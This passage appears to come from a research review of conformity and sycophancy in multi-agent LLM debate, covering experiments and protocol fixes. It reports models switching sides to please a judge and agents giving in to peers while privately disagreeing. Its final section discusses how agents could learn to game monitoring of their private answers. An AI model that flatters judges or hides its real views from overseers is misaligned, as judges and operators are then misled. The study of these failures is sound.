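| Model | Gave in | Score when it gave in | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score when it gave in, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
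| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In the two Qwen models and Gemma, agents that gave in to their peers still clearly represented the original premise. Llama agents hardly did so in the main experiment. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses before running these tests, which reduces the risk that they picked out a chance result. But the size of the effect depends on the cut-off. If the premise has to rank in the top 10, only Qwen3.5-4B scores above zero, at 0.12.

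The last two columns come from a version that hid the agent's earlier answer. In this version, all four models represented the original premise when they gave in, so they could work it out from the question without seeing "Madrid" in the transcript. Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, while Llama gave in less often. Whether an agent can see its earlier answer may affect its public answer as much as its peers do.

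A model that reads "Sagrada Familia" may represent Spain automatically, whatever it then answers, so Ni and Zou call their finding a retained premise rather than a belief. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer more than agents in a comparison condition did, though the difference was negligible in Llama. This result comes from questions that aren't about capitals, such as which country a person was born in, where the peers' answer fits many premises. On questions about capitals, like the example above, agents of three models never gave in, and the 14 Qwen3.6-27B agents that did showed no clear effect. The researchers therefore don't claim that agents infer a premise from their peers' answer. A low score for the original premise also doesn't prove that an agent accepted the answer it gave. The score fell to between 0.00 and 0.25 when a coordinator ordered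 agents to state a given answer, which they could do without changing their minds.

To test whether the retained premise could still affect the answer, the researchers pushed the activations of agents that had given in towards the original premise. The original answer then became the most likely continuation in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing towards an unrelated premise had the same effect in 8% and 9% of cases. So in these models, an agent about to repeat its peers' answer could sometimes still get from the original premise to the original answer.

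The same change had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Pushing directly towards the original answer worked in all four models, so the technique could change their answers. Gemma may not have been using the premise, or may have used it in a way that this intervention missed. The Qwen result is also tentative, because Ni and Zou hadn't specified this analysis in advance, they chose the strength of the push that worked best, and the margins of error for the two premises meet in the larger Qwen model.

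Using activations didn't make the agents' vote more accurate either. When three copies of a model debated freely, the researchers inferred each agent's preferred answer from its activations and took the most common one. After one round of discussion, this answer was right in 69 to 79% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 71 to 81% for the most common stated answer.

### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

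In a judged debate, the audience that matters is the judge. If a debater may choose its side and knows the judge's opinions, it can take the side that it would defend anyway or the one that the judge is likely to favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. (This is an earlier study than their experiment with judges who start out wrong.)

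They began with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Each model answered every question several times without a judge, and again after the researchers rephrased it. They kept the 145 questions that each of the four models answered consistently, and treated a model's repeated answer as its prior belief. The researchers call this a relatively weak way to measure belief.

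The model was then told that it would have to convince a judge, who was described as someone likely to disagree with its earlier answer. For instance, if the model had put duty above revenge, the judge might be a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. When asked to choose a side to defend, the model often switched to the judge's. All four models switched much less often when the judge was not described. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where there is no opponent, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

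Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy used to persuade. But unlike the agents in the workplace debates, these models were explicitly told to win the judge over, and choosing the side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that. The result shows that a model's choice of side can depend on what it knows about the judge, but not that it would make the same choice without an instruction to win.

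Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates that followed. It was told to be objective and did not play the person in the description, so the experiment can't show whether siding with that person would have helped the models. The models also had to argue for positions they hadn't chosen, which shows how they performed on each side.

All four models won more often when defending the position that matched their earlier answer. The clearest evidence comes from debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and each model argued both positions, partly because the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second when debaters took turns. The lone consultants were also more persuasive when defending their earlier answer. Carro and colleagues argue that, if lying means arguing against one's own belief, these results support the central claim of judged debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting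 a lie.

However, the judge may have agreed with the debaters from the start. Some of the dilemmas have an answer that most models would give, such as whether a judge in court should take a bribe. On such questions, a debater defending its own view is also defending the view that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably holds. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, and Carro and colleagues think its own views played a substantial role in its decisions. Having every model argue both sides doesn't remove this advantage, because the judge still prefers the same side. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look only at questions that the debater and the judge had answered differently before the debate.

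Ratings of the arguments themselves showed the opposite. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that a model had written for the two sides of a question, and was not shown the model's earlier answer. It usually rated the argument against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opposing case more. Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with people, who sometimes give more elaborate accounts when they lie, but they don't know whether this applies to language models. The models may also have needed more evidence for these positions because they were harder to defend. If so, models could argue better against their own answers and still lose more often.

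For supervision, which side a model chooses may matter more than how well it argues. Open consultancy and open debate help a judge partly because the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. If it instead argues for the answer it expects the judge to favour, a mistaken judge will hear a capable argument for the wrong answer and may treat it as independent confirmation.

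## Changes to the protocol that reduce social distortion

A debater can't argue towards the judge's opinion if it doesn't know what that opinion is. In the experiment with moral dilemmas, models switched sides much less often when the judge's opinion was hidden. Hiding it does little harm to the debate, because the judge's opinion is not evidence about the question. Peer discussion has no equally simple remedy, because an agent can't learn from its peers without knowing what they think.

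Evaluating a remedy for peer pressure requires measuring both how many changes from right to wrong it prevents and how many changes from wrong to right it prevents. Suppose 60 agents start with the right answer and 40 with a wrong one. During discussion, 20 of the first group switch to a wrong answer and 20 of the second switch to the right one. An instruction to ignore the others would prevent all 40 changes, so 60 agents would end up right with or without it. The independence prompt in Hao and colleagues' experiment had much the same effect.

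### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

In the usual discussion prompt, an agent sees its own last answer under one label and its peers' answers under another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. Their prompt lists all the answers in random order as opinions from agents, so the agent reads the same reasoning but isn't told which answer is its own. The change is meant to remove the agent's deference to its peers and its attachment to its own answer.

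In their version of the urn model from *Debate or Vote*, an agent no longer counts every answer equally. It adds a weight w(self) to the count for its own last answer and a different weight w(peer) for a peer's. When the two answers differ, *conformity* is the probability that the agent next gives the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the probability that it repeats its own. (Conformity in this sense includes changes made for good reasons.) The gap between them is

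conformity − obstinacy = [b(peer) − b(self) + w(peer) − w(self)] / total

Here b is the agent's count for each answer before the update, and the total is the sum of all its counts afterwards.

For example, an agent has a count of six for its own answer and four for its peer's. If, with identity labels, it gives its own answer a weight of one and its peer's a weight of three, both counts rise to seven and the gap is 0. If, without labels, it gives each a weight of two, the counts become eight and six, and the gap is −2/14, or −0.14. The labels have moved the agent 0.14 towards its peer. Choi and colleagues call this difference the *identity bias coefficient*. It is positive if the labels make the agent defer more to its peer and negative if they make it favour its own answer more.

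They tested five models on four sets of questions. Each test used five copies of one model, and each copy could read one other copy's output. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The table shows what agents did on medical questions when their peer disagreed.

| Model | Adopted peer's answer | Kept own | Adopted peer's answer, no labels | Kept own, no labels |
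|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

When identical agents read unlabelled answers in random order, nothing marks one answer as the agent's own, so the gap between the rates should average zero even if the agents choose at random. The nearly equal rates for the two Qwen models and GPT-OSS without labels therefore don't show that these agents reasoned better.

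The rates of harmful and helpful changes are more informative. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels cut the rate of harmful changes, in which right agents adopted a peer's wrong answer, by 64.3%. It cut the rate of helpful changes, in which wrong agents adopted a peer's right answer, by 14.9%. These reductions are relative, so their effect depends on the starting rates. If those were 70% and 85%, they would fall to about 25% and 72%. Among 100 right agents with a wrong peer and 100 wrong agents with a right peer, removing the labels would then preserve 45 right answers and prevent 13 corrections. These two pairings are about equally common when identical agents each read one peer, so average accuracy would rise. Harmful changes also fell by a larger proportion than helpful ones in most of the other combinations of model and question set.

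The group's final vote could still improve less than its average member does, or not at all. The main results cover bias and these two rates but not the accuracy of the vote, so they don't show whether a vote after anonymous discussion is more accurate than a vote without discussion.

Anonymity also doesn't hide how many agents gave each answer. If four peers oppose an agent, it sees their answer four times and its own once, with or without labels. When Choi and colleagues tested this setup with Qwen2.5-7B, the identity bias coefficient was smaller than with a single peer on every test, although they write in the main text that identity bias can grow with the number of peers. Removing labels may therefore help least when an agent is outnumbered. It may help more in longer discussions, since the coefficient rose in the second round.

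Removing labels needs no training and no extra calls to the model, but it discards information about who is reliable. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving one agent the role of a doctor. Without labels, the rate at which others adopted the doctor's answers fell from 52% to 35%, and for an agent with a general assistant's role it fell from 64% to 43%. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so removing the labels hid no real expertise, and the percentages could come from as few as 23 cases for the doctor and 14 for the assistant. Designers should also remove only the label, because when Ni and Zou hid an agent's earlier answer altogether, one model gave in to its peers far more often.

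### Mixing agreeable and stubborn agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. They wrote eight instructions, ranging from one that makes the agent a "troublemaker", who puts accuracy first even if that means disagreeing, to one that makes it a "peacemaker", who pleases the others even if accuracy suffers. They then tried combinations of these in five-round discussions between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents.

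They recommend mixing the two temperaments, but their results only weakly support this. The table shows accuracy on common-sense questions for two kinds of pair.

| Pair | One Qwen agent alone | Pair, no added instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

For two Qwen agents, the best of 45 combinations gained about a quarter of a point over no instruction. Luck could easily produce a gain that small in the highest of 45 scores on the same questions. The mixed pair gained about one point, and did best with two troublemakers rather than one troublemaker and one peacemaker. A group of three did best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. Both pairs still scored lower than a single Qwen agent.

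Temperament mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the mixed pair's best and worst combinations differed by 5.9 points. But the worst combinations typically contained highly agreeable agents, and the most agreeable agents had instructions to compromise on accuracy. The result is therefore better evidence against making every agent agreeable than for any particular mix.

Yao and colleagues measured how often agents abandoned right answers, but they don't report how often agents corrected wrong ones. Their main measure for the whole group, the *disagreement collapse rate*, is the share of discussions that end without every agent being right, out of those that begin divided with at least one agent right. This share includes discussions that end still divided, so agents can do badly on it by being stubborn as well as by giving way.

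Adding a judge helped these pairs more than changing their temperament. When another Qwen3-32B agent chose between the pair's answers, accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for two Qwen agents and from 81.0% to 86.5% for the mixed pair. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect. The judge requires an extra model call, and part of its benefit may come from having another capable model consider the question.

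Telling an agent to disagree may also change its tone without changing its position. In Qian's experiment with opinion questions, agents received friendly or hostile instructions at each turn. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of friendly replies and 10 to 19% of hostile ones, but they rarely changed the option they had chosen.

### Rewriting the question when agents copy each other

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) starts with an ordinary discussion and intervenes when it seems to go wrong. A program looks for agents that repeat their answers without reaching agreement, swap answers, or adopt a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation. When it finds any of these, a specially trained GPT-4o model rewrites the question, and the agents continue with the new version. The final answer depends on the agents' stated confidence, how many agents support it, and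 whether they have held it from the start.

To train the rewriter, Pitre and colleagues took 150 questions with known answers from each test. For each question, GPT-4o read the agents' explanations and the right answer, identified problems with the question and proposed three new versions. The researchers kept the version that worked best with three other models and trained the rewriter on the 100 most successful cases. For new questions, the rewriter has access to neither the answer nor the discussion.

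The table compares the full method with a version that leaves out rewriting, for groups of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral agents. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 questions, run three times. The last two columns compare the full method with ordinary discussion.

| Test | Accuracy without rewriting | Accuracy, full method | Rounds, ordinary discussion | Rounds, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of books | 63% | 80% | 3.78 | 3.52 |
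| Family relationships | 42% | 62% | 3.38 | 3.64 |
| Multi-step facts | 54% | 60% | 2.60 | 3.11 |
| Ethics | 70% | 78% | 2.10 | 2.59 |
| School mathematics | 88% | 96% | 2.37 | 2.83 |
| Trivia | 43% | 77% | 2.45 | 2.96 |

These gains are large, but much of the improvement probably comes from clearer questions. In one published example, agents read a story in which Wayne and Johanna each have a son called Matthew, and must work out how Johanna is related to Wayne's father. The rewritten version begins by stating that Wayne is Johanna's husband, which the agents previously had to infer. In a mathematics example, the rewriter lists the calculations in order. No baseline tests a single agent on the rewritten question, which would show how much of the gain comes from discussion.

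Pitre and colleagues report that sycophancy fell by 7 to 30%. In most of the cases they count as sycophancy, agents quickly agreed on a wrong answer with nearly identical explanations, so the measure can't show whether agents also became less willing to adopt right answers. Accuracy rose, which suggests that any such loss was smaller than the total gain, but clearer questions could have raised accuracy even if agents deferred to one another as much as before.

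Once the rewriter became active, agents usually agreed within one or two rounds, but the full method, including the earlier rounds, took longer than ordinary discussion on five of the six tests. Training the rewriter cost less than $2 per test, but it requires questions with known answers. The method also assumes that each question has a single correct answer. A rewriter trained on several tests together still raised accuracy by about 7% on the multi-step questions, so a team might not need a new one for every task.

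### Keeping the first answers

Recording each agent's answer before any exchange keeps that answer free of peer influence, and the usual procedure already includes this initial answer. Deciding by a vote on the initial answers prevents all the changes that discussion would cause, both helpful and harmful. In most of the comparisons described earlier, the vote did about as well as discussion or better, so for those models the helpful changes didn't outweigh the harmful ones by much.

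A protocol can also let agents talk and still give their first answers some weight. When Pitre and colleagues stopped favouring answers that agents had held from the start, accuracy fell on all six tests, by 1 to 8 points. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito argue that agents should exchange information and then act on their own decisions, without having to reach an explicit consensus. They expect this to work better in changing environments, where a group that keeps using several approaches can adapt.

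Voting can't select a right answer that only a few agents gave. In the ten-agent groups of Bertalanič and Fortuna, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group answered correctly. First answers could still serve as a warning if the system sent a question to a person whenever those answers were split but the discussion ended in unanimity. This is only a suggestion, and it would miss questions on which all the agents began with the same mistake.

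*Independent first answers* require separate calls that don't include the peers' responses. The discussion prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells each agent to work through the key steps again before reading its peers' responses, but those responses are in the same prompt. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so this instruction can change the order of the agent's reasoning but doesn't keep the peers' answers from influencing it. The prompt also tells agents to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific wrong number, formula or factual claim. This rule seems more promising because it often admits good corrections while excluding objections that rest only on what the majority thinks. It could still exclude a valid objection that the agent has overlooked a whole approach.

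*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) proposes that each agent examine and respond to a particular peer's reasoning before revising its own. In ordinary discussion, no agent is assigned to defend a correct solution against a mistaken majority or to tell a mistaken agent which step went wrong. Assigning these tasks could in principle improve both rates.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) offers indirect support from logic problems. Agents ended up right more than 90% of the time when they followed opinions they had rated highly, and less than 55% of the time when they didn't, except for one model. But agents may rate arguments better and answer correctly more often on easier problems, so this doesn't show that rating arguments causes the improvement.

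### Who speaks when, and to whom

If agents answer in turn, the first can influence all the others, and the last has seen every other answer. Having agents answer simultaneously removes this difference within a round, and many peer discussions already work this way. Only the first round is fully protected from influence, because after that every agent has read at least some of the others' answers.

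The case for simultaneous speaking rests mostly on this reasoning and on signs that order affects judges, not on a direct comparison between the two kinds of peer discussion. Simultaneous speaking also prevents agents from responding to a peer's newest point until the next round. Two agents that revise at the same time may adopt each other's answers and still disagree. Such swaps made up 10 to 15% of the sycophancy that Pitre and colleagues observed.

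Showing each agent fewer peers saves tokens but may not reduce conformity much. When Bertalanič and Fortuna varied the number of visible peers between two, four and nine, conformity was already high with two. Conformity rose further when they raised the temperature to make the first answers more varied.

Mixing different models is meant to reduce shared mistakes as well as social pressure, but the results depend on which models are combined. In Yao and colleagues' discussions on MMLU-Pro, two Qwen agents and one Llama scored 73.0%, compared with 72.1% for three Qwen agents and 65.2% for three Llama agents. On the common-sense questions, however, one Qwen and one Llama scored 81.0%, below both the Qwen pair (83.6%) and the Llama pair (83.7%). In Okawa's experiments, mixed groups weakened biased consensus. Carro and colleagues' diverse panels of seven judges did better than uniform ones on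 both rates, although the judges in the diverse panels also had different personas.

### Adding a dissenter

A single dissenting answer can make a model less likely to adopt a shared opinion, even if the dissenter is wrong. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with trivia questions for which the user had stated a wrong answer. Adding a second, different wrong answer cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of sycophantic answers from 25.2% to 12.4% and raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 87.6%. Since the user was always wrong, the test doesn't measure how often a dissenter would turn the model away from a correct opinion.

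*Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports that one agent arguing for the right answer helped against several ways of presenting group pressure, while defensive instructions in the prompt worked less generally. It recommends building structured dissent into the procedure, but leaves open whether this can work in deployed systems. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which agent is right. A system could assign an agent to oppose every majority, but that agent would also oppose correct majorities. It might also need limits like the word limit that stopped DeepMind's critic from winning by writing longer arguments.

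*Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026) proposes intervening more directly, by lowering the probability of words associated with the group's consensus while the agent writes its answer. This avoids further training but requires access to the model's output probabilities. It also requires a way to tell a harmful consensus from a useful one, because otherwise the penalty would also make an agent that is wrong less likely to adopt the right answer.

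### Training agents to resist pressure

Training could in principle teach an agent to distinguish pressure from evidence. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) aims for agents that use helpful contributions from peers and filter out noise and attempts to mislead them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains reasoning models for discussion, aiming to encourage them to compare competing solutions and correct errors through peer feedback. It also warns that more coherent debaters could amplify biased arguments or manipulate users more effectively.

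What agents learn depends on their peers in training. An agent can earn the full reward by never changing its answer if its peers are always wrong, or by always giving way if they are always right. To reward agents for checking arguments, training has to include both right and wrong peers, with arguments similar in length, confidence and style. Tests should also include both, because a test with only wrong peers can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

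These aims do not show that a trained agent will still yield to good arguments, and even resistance to pressure may be hard to achieve. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) studied financial agents that received a user's preferences along with their task. Models trained to resist this influence still lost accuracy when the researchers inserted preferences. Giving the agent a score for the reliability of the inserted text helped some model families moderately. The study concerns deference to users, so it is only indirect evidence about peer discussion.

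*Not Just RLHF* also finds that base models, which have not yet been trained on human preferences, are susceptible to group pressure. If that is right, changing the preference training alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

### Asking agents privately during the discussion

A program could also ask every agent for a private answer after each round and compare it with the public one. This would catch compliance, which was common in the workplace debates where agreement was advantageous. Someone relying on a committee's recommendation would want to know if a member privately disagreed with it.

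A mismatch between an agent's private and public answers is a reason to examine the question again, but it doesn't show which answer is right. In the factual discussions, agents gave the false answer more often in private than in public, so the private answer can't simply replace the public one.

If an agent's private answer has changed along with its public one, comparing the two won't reveal the change. Comparing the private answer with one recorded before the discussion would reveal it, but wouldn't show whether a good argument or peer pressure caused it. The system could then ask a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't read the discussion. That copy would be free of peer pressure, but it would also lack any useful evidence from the discussion.

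Monitoring adds one call per agent per round, so five agents debating for three rounds need 15 extra calls, each of which has to include the discussion so far. The two-channel experiments used private answers only to study the agents, so they don't show whether the extra calls would improve the group's decisions.

The method may also stop working if agents learn that someone reads their private answers. If an operator acts on these answers, an agent may adapt them to the operator, as it adapts its public answers to its peers. Training could make this worse. A model that loses reward whenever its public and private answers differ can avoid the penalty by repeating the group's answer in both places. Keeping private answers out of the reward would remove that incentive, but an agent could still learn about the monitoring from its instructions or from descriptions of such systems in its training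 text.
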